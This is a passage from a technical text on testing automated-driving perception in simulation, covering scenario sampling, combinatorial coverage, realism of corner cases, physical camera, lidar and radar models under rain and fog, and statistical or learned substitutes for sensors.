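The first two lines load a road map and a library of road users. `Range(0, 20)` makes every rain rate between 0 and 20 mm/h equally likely. The upper limit follows the manufacturers' framework, in which tyres don't aquaplane below about 20 mm/h on a road designed for 100 km/h. `TruncatedNormal` draws the coat's reflectance from a bell curve centred on 0.3 and cut off at 0.05 and 0.8. The car, which Scenic calls `ego`, starts at a random place on the road at 25 m/s, with the pedestrian 150 m ahead. The library normally keeps pedestrians on the pavement, so the program has to allow this one onto the road.

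The name `rain` stands for a single draw wherever it appears, so the depth of water on the road and the reflectance of the wet coat depend on the same rain rate. If Scenic draws a rain rate of 12 mm/h, a factor of 0.05 and a dry reflectance of 0.25, the road has 0.6 mm of water on it and the wet coat reflects 0.25 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.19 of the light. If the programmer had written `Range(0, 20)` in each place instead, Scenic would have drawn separate rain rates for the road and the coat.

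After drawing all the values, Scenic checks the constraints. The built-in ones require that objects not overlap and that each lie within its permitted region. The last line adds the requirement that the pedestrian be visible from the car. The van rarely blocks the view on a straight road, but it can on a right-hand bend. If any check fails, Scenic discards the whole scene, including the rain rate, and starts again. This method, called rejection sampling, becomes slow when few draws pass, though Scenic can sometimes rule out parts of the map in advance.

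Rejection also changes the distributions. If the van hides the pedestrian more often on bends, bends will be rarer in the accepted scenes than on the map, and an engineer who later estimates a failure rate has to allow for this. Scenic's ordinary sampling doesn't use the scores of earlier scenes, so concentrating on failures requires a search program to choose the values.

A parameter in the program has no effect unless the simulator uses it. The names `rain_rate` and `reflectance` were made up for this example, so someone has to write the code that passes them to the lidar model. Even a simulator's own weather settings may not reach every sensor. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases*, criticised two widely used simulators, CARLA and LGSVL, for simulating weather mainly as a visual effect that did not change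 the lidar output. A search in such a simulator would give engineers false confidence that fog never harms lidar. They can catch this problem by changing one parameter at a time and checking that the sensor output changes.

### Ten billion combinations

Ten parameters with ten values each give 10¹⁰, or ten billion, concrete scenarios. At one minute per simulation, running them all would take about 19,000 years on one computer, or 19 years on a thousand.

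Combinatorial coverage requires only that every pair of values from two different parameters occur together in at least one scenario, which takes far fewer scenarios than trying every full combination. Ten parameters with ten values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, so there are 4,500 pairs of values to cover. Each scenario covers 45 of them.

A simple construction covers every pair of values in 121 scenarios. The parameters are numbered i = 0 to 9, and each temporarily has eleven values, 0 to 10. Each choice of two numbers a and b from 0 to 10 gives one scenario, in which parameter i takes the remainder of a + ib after division by 11. Because 11 is prime, the values of any two parameters determine a and b, so every pair occurs exactly once. The eleventh value can then be replaced with any of the real ten. Adding a third number c and using a +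 ib + i²c covers every triple in 11³ = 1,331 scenarios.

| What the scenarios must include | Number of combinations | Scenarios that suffice | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 4,500 | 121 | 2 hours |
| Every triple of values | 120,000 | 1,331 | 22 hours |
| Every full combination | 10 billion | 10 billion | 19,000 years |

A reduced set of scenarios can miss a failure that needs more conditions at once than the set is designed to cover. For example, a camera might miss a stopped car only when the sun is low, the windscreen is dusty and the car is about as bright as the road. If each condition is one of ten possible values of its parameter, the 121 scenarios include at most 121 of the 1,000 combinations of these three parameters, so the chance that they include the right one is at most about one in eight. The 1,331 scenarios are certain to include it, but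 they can miss a failure that needs four specific values.

The chance of finding a failure depends on how wide a range of conditions causes it. If the camera fails whenever all of those parameters are at one of their lowest three values, 2.7% of all scenarios fail, and 121 scenarios drawn at random would include at least one of them 96% of the time. The chosen values can miss a failure with a very narrow range. With the sun's height in steps of 10°, no scenario tests a problem that occurs only between 3° and 7°. Some pairs, such as heavy rain and a dry road, are impossible, and engineers have to exclude them without losing the other pairs covered by the scenarios that contained them.

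The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association considers listing combinations of conditions insufficient, and narrows them down by looking at causes. It combines two disturbances of one sensor only if their mechanisms can amplify each other, and excludes combinations whose mechanisms offset each other or don't interact. For example, rain and a dark coat both weaken the lidar echo, so they belong in a combined test.

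For blocked views, the association also drops any scenario that a more dangerous one covers. Once bends are included, a large vehicle ahead can hide other vehicles in nine positions. Four of these lead to the same manoeuvres as closer positions that leave less time to react, so five remain. This reasoning is sound for geometry but riskier for weather, because heavy rain isn't always worse than drizzle. In drizzle, a driver or an automatic system may leave the wipers off.

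The rule about amplification depends on engineers understanding how the disturbances interact. They understand how an echo weakens, but a neural network can fail on a combination that no optical or electrical principle connects, such as an unusual coat in front of an unusual wall. For cars with several sensors, the framework pools the scenarios for each sensor, so engineers may have to add combinations that affect two sensors at once, such as the sun dazzling the camera while a manhole cover causes a radar error. Testing a random sample of combinations alongside the selected ones gives some protection against both gaps.

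### Which cases are realistic

*Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies and includes scenario realism among the categories of limitation that researchers discuss. Checking a scene's parameters against hard constraints is easy, but it is harder to decide what to do with a scene that is possible yet looks odd.

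The joint probability of a scene's parameters is a better test of realism than whether each parameter lies within its usual range. With many parameters, the range test rejects most real scenes. If the usual range contains 90% of the values of each of ten independent parameters, only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of real scenes pass. However, estimates of joint probability are least reliable for rare combinations, where there are few recordings or none.

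Engineers search in simulation because recordings contain few corner cases, so a filter that accepts only scenarios that resemble the recordings will remove the cases they were looking for. Replaying past accidents has the same limit. It can test a system on known dangers, as Li and colleagues observe, but it cannot discover new ones.

If a combination never occurs in T hours of recordings, engineers can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/T per hour. With 10,000 hours of data, the combination could still occur once every 3,300 hours. At that rate, a test fleet of 100 cars, each driving eight hours a day, would encounter this supposedly unrealistic combination about every four days.

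Without a realism filter, the search would fill up with implausible scenes. Engineers can use past data to check each element of a scene, and physical reasoning to check whether the elements can occur together. If people have measured a similar coat, rain rate and sunlight, and nothing prevents them from coinciding, the scene stays in. Engineers record its estimated probability next to its robustness value and note how much data supports the estimate. They can then decide which failures to investigate first without having deleted any.

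The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association sets a firmer limit, following a United Nations principle: it evaluates only accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its definition of "foreseeable" allows for expert knowledge as well as past cases, so a combination of parameters doesn't need a precedent. The evaluation excludes events that are preventable but unforeseeable, which developers are to collect as they occur and use to improve the system. This limit is reasonable for a pass-or-fail test, since a manufacturer cannot prepare for everything, but it would be too narrow for a search, because some of the excluded events would then be discovered only through a crash.

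How realistic a combination is also depends on whether one element can cause another, as glare caused the first collision in Arizona. A filter that multiplied the elements' separate probabilities would give such a scene far too low a probability.

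## Simulating cameras, lidars and radars from physics

After the search program picks a concrete scenario, such as a pedestrian in a wet coat in 16 mm/h of rain, the simulator has to compute what each sensor would output. A physical sensor model traces the light or radio waves from the scene to the receiver, then simulates the electronics. Most of the equations are old and well tested, and much of the error comes from the numbers engineers put into them and the effects they leave out.

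### Four stages and four kinds of model

ISO is preparing a common vocabulary for such models. Its draft *Passenger cars — Simulation model classification* (December 2025) had become a final draft by June 2026, according to *Passenger cars*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN. The draft divides a sensor into four stages.

| Stage | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal propagation | Light travels through the air and the lens | A laser pulse travels out, reflects and returns through the optics | A radio wave travels out through the antenna and housing, reflects and returns |
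| Sensing technology | Pixels turn light into charge, then into numbers | A photodetector turns light into a voltage | The receiver turns the echo into a digital signal |
| Digital signal processing | Software corrects the image and sets the exposure | Software extracts the detection list | Software extracts distance, speed and direction |
| Sensor function | Software recognises objects | Software groups, classifies and tracks objects | Software groups, classifies and tracks objects |

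Engineers testing perception software run the software itself as the last stage and model only the first three. The third is hard to model because it is often a supplier's unpublished firmware.

ISO also distinguishes four ways of designing a model. An ideal model reports the true position of the pedestrian in the rain, converted into the sensor's coordinates. In ISO's example, it also reports objects hidden behind others. A statistical model produces output that resembles recordings of the real sensor. A phenomenological model starts from the true position and applies rules for known weaknesses, such as "in heavy rain, delete pedestrians beyond a certain distance". A physical model computes the echo from the pedestrian's coat, and the pedestrian is missing from the output only if that echo is too weak to detect.

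ISO considers physical models usually the most faithful. But if engineers enter the wrong reflectance for a wet coat, a physical model's output will be precise but wrong, and a crude rule fitted to measurements of wet coats may be more accurate. Physical models are attractive for search because they can simulate combinations of conditions that nobody has recorded, whereas a phenomenological model includes only the sensor weaknesses its programmer already knew about.

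The draft gives each model a five-part code. For example, a camera model that passes finished renderings to the real software has the code 3 / 1 / 1 / 3.1 / 1+2. The third number means that its sensing technology is ideal, so its pixels have no noise. The codes don't cover individual sensor effects, so two camera models can have the same code even if only one produces lens flare. Anyone searching for glare failures therefore also has to ask for a list of effects.

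An older classification has a similar gap, because it sorts models by data format rather than accuracy. *State-of-the-Art Sensor Models for Virtual Testing of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Schlager, Muckenhuber and colleagues, 2020) calls a model low-fidelity if it takes in and returns object lists, and high-fidelity if it takes in a three-dimensional scene and returns raw data, but raw data can be badly wrong. *Configurable Sensor Model Architecture for the Development of Automated Driving Systems* (Schmidt, Schlager and colleagues, 2021) puts each sensor effect in its own module and runs the modules in sequence, so that engineers can add or remove an effect and see what changes. The order of the modules can matter as much as their content, as the camera shows.

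### Cameras

A camera model starts with a renderer, a program that computes how much light reaches the lens from each direction. A path tracer follows rays backwards from each pixel, lets them bounce between surfaces until they reach a light source, and averages many paths. Game engines use faster approximations that can miss unusual paths. For example, light from a low sun ahead can reflect off the dashboard, then off the inside of the windscreen and into the lens. A renderer can reproduce this reflection only if someone has modelled the inside of the car.

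The renderer also has to preserve the real brightness values. An image made for a screen usually has 256 levels per colour, and the graphics engine compresses the sky and the shadows to fit them, which discards brightness information that no later stage can restore.

The lens bends straight lines, blurs fine detail and darkens the corners of the image. It also produces flare, in which some light from a bright source reflects between the glass surfaces and lands elsewhere as spots, and some spreads across the image as a faint veil. ISO's draft allows engineers to feed a rendered image either into a lens model or straight into the model of the image chip. If they feed an ordinary rendering straight into the chip model, the simulated camera has no flare.

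Each pixel on the chip collects electrons in proportion to brightness and exposure time until it is full. A pixel that holds up to 10,000 electrons and has electronic noise of 5 electrons covers a brightness range of 2,000 to 1. A street with the sun in view has a far wider range, so many car cameras combine long and short exposures. If the chip takes these one after the other, a moving object shifts between them, and a flickering LED traffic light may be lit in one and dark in the next.

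Light arrives at random, so a pixel that collects N electrons on average fluctuates by about √N. Suppose the shaded back of a stopped car gives 100 electrons per pixel and the road behind it gives 120. The difference is 20, and the noise on the car is √(100 + 5²), or about 11. If glare from a low sun adds 2,000 electrons to every pixel, the difference is still 20, but the noise rises to √(2,100 + 5²), or about 46. To separate the car from the road as reliably as before, the software would have to average 17 times as many pixels.

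If a programmer adds the noise before the veil, the noise stays at 11. The picture looks just as hazy to a person, but a neural network can recover the car by stretching the contrast. A search in that simulator would give false confidence about glare, even though the model includes both flare and noise.

Motion blur depends on the exposure time. If a car turns at 20° per second and the shutter is open for 10 milliseconds, the view shifts by 0.2°. With pixels 0.03° wide, that smears edges over nearly 7 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide spans only about 12 pixels at 77.1 m. To simulate the blur, the renderer has to compute several moments within the exposure and average them before the chip model adds noise. Many chips read their rows one after another, so each row has to be rendered at its own time.

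The camera's processor then reconstructs the colours, suppresses noise, compresses the brightness range and chooses the next exposure. ISO recommends that the model use the same exposure control as the real camera when the scene changes over time. A camera leaving a dark tunnel may need several frames to adapt. If that takes 0.3 s, a car at 25 m/s travels 7.5 m while its camera image is nearly white. A simulator that renders every frame at the ideal exposure does not reproduce this failure.

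### Lidars

A simple lidar model casts one ray per pulse, finds the first surface it hits, and computes the echo's strength from the distance, the angle of incidence and the surface's reflectance. The simulation must also move the car during each sweep. At ten sweeps per second and 25 m/s, the car travels 2.5 m between the first pulse and the last, so a model that freezes the scene puts many of the points in the wrong place.

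A real lidar pulse is wider than a ray. With a divergence of 3 milliradians, it is about 23 cm across at 77.1 m, so part of it can hit the pedestrian's arm while the rest hits a wall behind, returning two echoes. To reproduce this, the model splits each pulse into many rays and adds up their echoes over time. A 5-nanosecond pulse spans 0.75 m of measured distance, so two surfaces closer together than that produce one merged echo, and the lidar may record a point in the empty space between them.

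The model then adds noise to the voltage and applies the detection threshold. Sunlight raises the noise because the receiver collects it along with the echoes. If the firmware raises its threshold in response, the lidar loses weak echoes, and if it doesn't, more false points appear. A reflective road sign can return so much light that it spills into neighbouring directions and surrounds the sign with false points, whereas the one-ray model places a single clean point on the sign.

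### How far the lidar can see in rain

Rasshofer, Spies and Spies (2011), in *Influences of weather phenomena on automotive laser radar systems*, worked out early how weather disturbs a car's lidar. Later models mostly use a shorter equation. For a target that fills the beam, the received power is proportional to

ρ e^(−2αR) / R²

where ρ is the target's reflectance and R its distance. The extinction coefficient α describes how quickly the rain weakens the beam per metre, and the factor of 2 is there because the light travels both ways. The R² appears because the coat scatters light in all directions, and the receiver catches a share that shrinks with the square of the distance. If the target is narrower than the beam, it also intercepts a shrinking share of the pulse. The echo from a thin pole therefore falls as 1/R³, and the echo from something smaller than the beam in both directions falls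 as 1/R⁴.

Let R₀ be the greatest distance at which the lidar detects the dry coat in clear air. The weakest detectable echo is then proportional to ρ/R₀². At the maximum range in rain the echo has exactly this strength, so

e^(−2αR) / R² = 1 / R₀²

Taking the square root and then the logarithm gives

ln R + αR = ln R₀

An engineer can solve R = R₀ e^(−αR) by guessing R, calculating the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. With an assumed R₀ of 100 m, R is 84.5 m for α = 0.002 per metre and 74.3 m for α = 0.004 per metre. The pedestrian example requires a first detection at 77.1 m, so the robustness value is +7.4 m in the first case and −2.8 m in the second.

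This assumes that one detectable echo is enough. *Predicting the Influence of Rain on LIDAR in ADAS* (Goodin, Carruth and colleagues, 2019) simulated a car approaching a concrete barrier and found that a rain rate of 45 mm/h shortened the detection distance by only 6 m. In lighter rain, other factors limited the distance, such as the spacing of the laser beams, the barrier's reflectance and the program that grouped the points. The 84.5 m in the pedestrian example is therefore an upper limit on what the perception software could achieve.

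### Rain coefficients and their units

To use the equation, engineers need α for a given rain rate. Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, quote a formula that predicts measured values in rain to within 25%: α = 1.45 r^0.64, where r is the rain rate in mm/h and α is in decibels per kilometre. Decibels are logarithmic, so dividing by 4,343 converts α to the per-metre coefficient in the exponential. At 16 mm/h the formula gives 8.55 dB/km, or 0.00197 per metre. The example's values of 0.002 and 0.004 therefore correspond to rain rates of about 16 and 48 mm/h.

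*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar formula. Goodin and colleagues fitted their formula to the echoes that a real lidar received in rain. Neither group gives a unit for its formula.

| Source | Formula for α | Unit | α at 16 mm/h, per metre | Range if R₀ = 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilic and colleagues | 1.45 r^0.64 | dB/km | 0.0020 | 84.7 m |
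| Weihmayr and colleagues | 1.076 r^0.67 | not printed, dB/km fits | 0.0016 | 87.1 m |
| Goodin and colleagues | 0.01 r^0.6 | not printed, per metre fits | 0.053 | 25.7 m |

The third coefficient is about 27 times the first. Goodin and colleagues measure distance in metres, and their formula would give almost no loss if read in dB/km, so "per metre" is the only sensible reading. The fit may include effects other than rain in the air. If a wall 10 m away reflects 30% less light when it is wet, treating the whole loss as attenuation in the air gives α = 0.018 per metre. Applying that coefficient to a pedestrian 77 m away makes the loss grow with distance, although it should occur only once, at the target.

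A fitted factor can also cancel out a unit error. Weihmayr and colleagues' equation for received power gives the weather loss as 10^(−γR/1000), where R is the range in metres and γ is the attenuation. If γ is in dB/km, the round-trip loss should be 10^(−γR/5000), so the printed equation makes the loss in decibels five times too large. When Weihmayr and colleagues fitted the model to their fog measurements, they had to multiply the attenuation by 0.199, almost exactly one fifth. That may be a coincidence, but an engineer who corrected the equation and kept the 0.199 would make fog far too transparent.

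Another way to calculate α is to use Mie theory, the exact solution for how a sphere scatters light, to add up the light that individual drops remove from the beam. Kilic and colleagues multiply the sum by π/4, because a drop of diameter D has a cross-section of πD²/4. *Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses π/8 instead, which halves α and would extend the range at 16 mm/h of rain from about 84.5 to 91 m.

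Even with correct units, rain rate determines α only loosely, because the same amount of water can fall as many small drops or a few large ones. *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) describes an earlier attempt to estimate rain rate from the attenuation of a lidar beam. The estimate differed by 55% from the reading of an instrument that measures drops.

Fog weakens the beam much more. For visibility below 500 m, the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation *Prediction methods required for the design of terrestrial free-space optical links* (2025) gives an attenuation of 17/V dB/km, where V is the visibility in kilometres. At 50 m visibility, the attenuation is 340 dB/km, and the example lidar would detect the pedestrian only within about 20 m. The formula defines visibility as the distance at which 2% of the light remains. Most instruments use 5%,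 which gives a shorter visibility for the same fog, so using their readings without conversion overstates the attenuation by 31%.

### The wet coat

With the attenuation formula quoted by Kilic and colleagues, rain in the air never causes a failure in the example. Even at 20 mm/h, the scenario's maximum, the lidar detects the coat from 83 m. A search that modelled only this effect of rain would therefore find no failures caused by rain for this pedestrian.

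But the coat gets wet too. In the example scenario, it loses 2% of its dry reflectance for each mm/h of rain, which leaves 68% at 16 mm/h. Because the range in clear air is proportional to the square root of the reflectance, R₀ drops from 100 m to 82.5 m. Attenuation by the rain then reduces the range to 71.5 m and the robustness value to −5.6 m. The wet coat reduces the range more than the attenuation does. The 2% is an assumption, and real fabrics will differ, but the example shows how a search can miss a failure because the simulation lacks one material property.

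Reflectance also matters in dry weather. Lidar makers usually state the range for a target that reflects 90% of the light. If the coat reflects 30%, the middle of the values assumed in the scenario, an R₀ of 100 m corresponds to a stated range of 173 m. The same lidar detects a coat that reflects 5% only within 41 m, and it does not meet the 77.1 m requirement for any coat that reflects less than about 18%.

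### Raindrops as false targets

Each drop also sends light back. Kilic and colleagues calculate the average attenuation from all drops, then place only the larger drops at random positions in the beam and compute their echoes. If the strongest of these exceeds the target's echo, the model moves the point to the drop. If neither echo reaches the threshold, the model removes the point. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) also places individual drops, up to 6 mm across, and traces each laser ray to see whether it hits one.

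Only drops close to the sensor can return a stronger echo than a pedestrian. In a beam that widens by 3 milliradians from a point, a drop 2 mm across that reflects 2% of the light returns an echo about 22 times as strong as the one from the wet coat at 77.1 m if the drop is 2 m away. At 5 m, the drop's echo is only half as strong as the coat's. A real beam is already several millimetres wide when it leaves the sensor, which weakens the nearest echoes. In many lidars the emitter and receiver also sit side by side, so the receiver's field of view covers little or none of the beam close to the sensor.

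Goodin and colleagues left such echoes out because earlier studies had found that rain was very unlikely to cause false points in modern lidars. Weihmayr and colleagues, who placed a pedestrian dummy in artificial rain and fog, had to subtract false lidar points from their counts. Both can be right, because whether false points appear depends on the sensor's geometry and on which echo it reports. A lidar that keeps only the strongest echo can miss the pedestrian if a drop in front returns a stronger one, while a lidar that also records the last echo detects both.

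Goodin and colleagues' model overstates range noise in heavy rain. In the measurements behind it, almost all errors were below 2% of the distance, but the model uses 2% as the standard deviation, which makes about one error in three larger than that. At 77.1 m the points would scatter by about 1.5 m, enough to break up the shape of a pedestrian. Kilic and colleagues derive the noise from the signal strength and the sensor's stated accuracy, which gives errors of centimetres for a lidar accurate to a few centimetres. A search would find many failures with the first model that it would not find with the second.

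### Water on the sensor and spray from the road

Raindrops that stick to a lidar's cover bend its beam. According to *A Multivariable Model for Predicting Automotive LiDAR Visibility Under Driving-In-Rain Conditions* (2026), earlier studies found that these drops have a disproportionate effect compared with rain in the air. The paper also reports that most models omit the drops or assume one fixed type of cover. It describes wind-tunnel tests of more than 35 cover materials and warns that a water-repellent coating that helps a driver see may not help a lidar.

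Speed makes this worse. Medium-sized raindrops fall at about 4 m/s, so the upright front of a car moving at 25 m/s collects roughly six times as much water per unit area as the ground does, if the airflow carries none of it away. In 16 mm/h of rain, the sensor's cover therefore receives the equivalent of 100 mm/h. A simulator that applies the weather report's rain rate to the cover will put far too little water on it.

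Spray thrown up by tyres has been a known gap in sensor simulation for years. Berk, Dura and colleagues (2019), in *A Stochastic Physical Simulation Framework to Quantify the Effect of Rainfall*, named it as a challenge they had not addressed, and Weihmayr and colleagues still listed it as future work in 2024. Spray is hard to model because it depends on the amount of water on the road, the tyres, the speed and the wind, and because the cloud moves with the vehicle ahead. It can also persist after the rain stops, so a scenario with the rain rate set to zero may still need to include it.

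### Radars

For a radar, the received power is

P = P_t G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

where P_t is the transmitted power, G the antenna gain (how strongly the antenna concentrates power in one direction) and λ the wavelength. The radar cross-section σ is an area that expresses how strongly the target reflects towards the radar. Power falls with the fourth power of distance because the wave spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. A target with half the cross-section therefore shortens the range by only 16%.

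The fourth power also makes radar's range less sensitive to rain. Weihmayr and colleagues' formulas give slightly higher attenuation for radar than for lidar in rain of 16 mm/h, but a radar with a range of 100 m in clear air would still reach about 92 m, against 87 m for the lidar. In their tests with artificial rain of 98 mm/h, the radar also recorded more points than expected at distances up to 15 m, which attenuation alone can't explain.

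The cross-section is harder to model than it appears from the equation, because a car reflects from many places at once, such as its number plate and wheel arches, and these echoes add up or cancel depending on their relative timing. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radars, the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so moving one reflecting point back by about 1 mm can make echoes cancel instead of adding up. Because no model of a real car is that exact, many simulators represent the car by a small set of points, called scattering centres, and let their strengths vary at random.

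Multipath produces ghost targets. If a pedestrian stands 40 m ahead and a metal crash barrier runs along the road 3 m to the right, some of the radar wave bounces off the barrier to the pedestrian and returns the same way. The radar then reports a second pedestrian at the mirror image of the first, behind the barrier, about 40.4 m away and 8.5° to the right. A model that allows only one reflection per ray can't produce this ghost. The road surface also reflects the wave, and the direct and reflected waves can cancel at certain distances, so that a real target fades briefly as the car approaches.

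A typical car radar sends a rapid series of signals, each rising steadily in frequency. Software finds the distance from the frequency difference between the outgoing signal and the echo, and the speed from how the echo's phase changes from one signal to the next. If the signals are 50 microseconds apart, the radar can distinguish speeds only within ±19.5 m/s, so a stationary pedestrian appears to be moving away at 13.9 m/s when the car approaches at 25 m/s. Real radars vary the timing to resolve this ambiguity, but the correction can fail when the echo is weak. A radar model that copies the true speed from the simulator leaves out both the ambiguity and its correction.

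Radars on other cars also interfere. Their signals travel only one way, so they lose power with the square of the distance. If a pedestrian with a cross-section of 1 m² and an oncoming car with an identical radar are both 77.1 m away, the car's direct signal arrives with about 75,000 times the power of the pedestrian's echo. Processing suppresses most of it because the two radars' signals rarely match in timing and frequency. The rest raises the noise and can hide the pedestrian. On the rare occasions when the signals do match, a ghost target appears. A simulator has to model the other cars' radars to reproduce these effects.

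### What the environment model must supply

In ISO's draft, an environment model describes the state of the simulated world and a propagation model describes how waves behave in it. Most 3D scenes lack some of the surface information that the propagation model needs, because artists build them to look right to people.

Colour doesn't reliably predict reflectance at a lidar's wavelength, which is often 905 nanometres, just outside the visible range. Many black dyes hardly absorb at that wavelength, so one black coat may reflect strongly while another of the same shade doesn't. For cars, *Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather* gives reflectances from 4% for black to 80% for white. Radar models need the materials' electrical properties and their roughness relative to the 4 mm wavelength. A plastered wall that scatters light in all directions can reflect radar like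 a mirror.

Small geometric details matter more to the sensors than to a human viewer. Game designers often draw a wire fence as a flat surface with a partly transparent picture on it. A camera model can use this surface, but a lidar model that doesn't handle the transparency either treats the fence as a solid wall or misses it. Fence wires are also narrower than the lidar beam, so a real lidar receives weak echoes from the fence and others from whatever is behind it.

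Water darkens cloth and asphalt, and a film of it makes the road reflect like a mirror. The lidar pulse then bounces forwards, away from the car, so fewer points come back from the road, and the headlights of other cars appear twice in the camera image. Water also absorbs light much more strongly at 1,550 nanometres, which some lidars use, than at 905. But according to the ITU, attenuation by falling rain hardly depends on wavelength in this range, because the drops are so much larger than the waves. An engineer can therefore use the same α for both lidars, but needs a different reflectance for wet surfaces at each wavelength.

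*Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather* reports finding no empirical formula for the light that rain scatters back to the sensor, and it fills such gaps with Mie theory. Mie theory assumes spherical particles, but large raindrops flatten as they fall.

### The cost of computing it

Lidar takes the least computation to simulate of the three. If a lidar fires 115,000 pulses per sweep at ten sweeps a second, and the simulator traces 20 rays per pulse, each second of driving requires 23 million rays. A graphics processor that traces a billion rays a second would trace them in about a fortieth of a second.

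Simulating a camera takes far more computation. An image of 8.3 million pixels, with 1,000 light paths per pixel and five bounces per path, requires about 41 billion ray segments. At 30 images a second, the same processor would take about 21 minutes to simulate each second of driving, and a search with 1,000 runs of ten seconds each would take 144 days. Programs that clean up images rendered from fewer paths greatly reduce this time, but they work by smoothing and may remove the faint edge between a grey car and a bright road.

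Exact radar simulation takes too much computation for whole scenes. Solving the wave equations directly requires a grid about ten times finer than the wavelength, or about 250 billion cells for the space around a single car. *A Survey on Modelling of Automotive Radar Sensors for Virtual Test* (Magosi, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that, for this reason, developers almost completely avoided purely physical radar models in scenario-based testing and used ray tracing with added random noise instead. The survey also reported a significant discrepancy between real sensors and most models, giving tyre spray and multipath as examples.

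Simulating rain takes a lot of computation if the simulator places every drop. At 16 mm/h, the standard drop-size formula gives about 3,500 drops per cubic metre, so a single lidar beam passes nearly 4,000 drops on its way to the pedestrian at 77.1 m. This is why Kilic and colleagues average the small drops and place only the large ones. Their method leaves out groups of drops whose echoes add up, a limitation they accept to keep the calculation simple.

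## Statistical, learned and reconstructed sensor data

A physical camera simulation can need 21 minutes of computing for each second of driving, and its results depend on material values that engineers have to measure or guess. They can instead skip simulating the sensors and add errors to the true object list, alter a real recording, rebuild a recorded drive as a three-dimensional scene, or have a neural network generate the sensor data.

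An altered object list can test only the planner, because it bypasses the perception software. *Review of the Learning-based Camera and Lidar Simulation Methods for Autonomous Driving* (Haghighi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes models that output raw sensor data from models that output objects. All four alternatives usually start from recordings, which is a drawback when searching for situations that few recordings contain.

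### Fitting a perception error model

A perception error model is a statistical model that replaces both the sensor and the perception software in a simulation. It takes the simulator's true object list, adds realistic errors by deleting some objects and shifting others, and passes the result to the planner.

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted such a model to nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded street scenes of 20 seconds each, with the true objects marked twice a second. They replayed the recordings through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and matched the objects it reported with true objects up to 10 m away. They divided the car's surroundings into cells by distance, direction and how much of the object was visible. Each cell has seven parameters, five for the errors in distance and angle and two for how detection changes from one moment to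 the next.

These last two parameters form a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Let a be the chance that the software loses a detected pedestrian in the next sweep, and b the chance that it finds a missed one again. In the long run it detects the pedestrian in a share b/(a + b) of sweeps, and a miss lasts 1/b sweeps on average. Two chains with the same detection rate can behave very differently:

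| a | b | Detection rate | Average length of a miss | Misses lasting at least 5 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 1.1 sweeps | 0.01% |
| 0.022 | 0.2 | 90% | 5 sweeps | 41% |

In the first row, the errors are independent from one sweep to the next. At ten sweeps a second, five missed sweeps in a row take half a second, and a car at 25 m/s covers 12.5 m in that time. If the misses begin when the pedestrian is 85 m away, the first detection comes at 72.5 m, which violates the 77.1 m requirement. A simulation with independent errors would almost never produce five misses in a row, so the planner would look safer than it is.

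The chain captures only part of the correlation. The model draws position errors independently at each step, and each object has its own chain, so the model can't reproduce effects like glare, which might hide a whole row of cars at once.

Piazzoni and colleagues simulated 500 runs of Apollo driving towards a jaywalking pedestrian with each of several models. The car came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the model fitted to camera data alone, and in none with the lidar model. Both models detected the pedestrian about equally often, but the camera model's position errors kept the planner from recognising the danger.

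### What an error model cannot reveal

A search over a perception error model can find sequences of known errors that make the planner fail, but not new reasons for perception to fail. If nobody drove towards a low sun while recording, the model contains no glare errors, so the search won't find any however many runs it tries.

Adding variables such as weather to the model soon leaves too little data for each combination of conditions. Distance steps of 10 m, direction steps of 30° and four levels of visibility give 480 cells within 100 m of the car. Adding ten rain rates and ten coat reflectances would raise the number to 48,000, more than the roughly 40,000 labelled moments in nuScenes. For a cell without data, the method of Piazzoni and colleagues assumes the average of its neighbours. This is sensible for ordinary driving, but it smooths away any corner case that occupies a single cell.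 Their model also produces no false detections, because it computes errors only for objects that exist.

### A fast substitute for the detector

In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate a lidar detector. The surrogate takes each object's position, speed, size and degree of occlusion as input. It outputs the probability that the detector would report the object and a distribution for the reported position.

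On a laptop processor, one frame of simulation took 1.644 s with the detector and 0.087 s with the surrogate. A search of 1,000 ten-second runs, at ten frames a second, would take about 46 hours with the detector and 2.4 hours with the surrogate.

In one test, a car ahead changed lanes and revealed a parked car. The following car braked at full force after 13.5 s with either the detector or the surrogate, but never used more than about 9% of its braking with the true object list. In a larger set of drives, the car hit other vehicles 60 times with the detector, 63 times with the surrogate and 23 times with the true list. The surrogate matched the detector less closely on route completion. The car completed 82% of its route on average with the detector and 94% with the surrogate, because the detector sometimes misidentified street furniture as an obstacle and the surrogate cannot produce false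 detections.

Sadeghi and colleagues trained and tested the surrogate on simulated lidar from CARLA, so it imitates the detector's behaviour in the simulator, which may differ from its behaviour on the road. For example, if fog doesn't affect the simulated lidar, it won't affect the surrogate either.

### Injecting errors without fitting them

Engineers can also invent the errors. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a program that corrupts the object list in six ways, which they call hallucinations. It can delete a vehicle, add one that doesn't exist, blank out a sector, shift positions in distance, shift them in angle, or delay the whole list. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a one-way street on which five other cars had right of way. The program was active in slightly more than half of the simulations.

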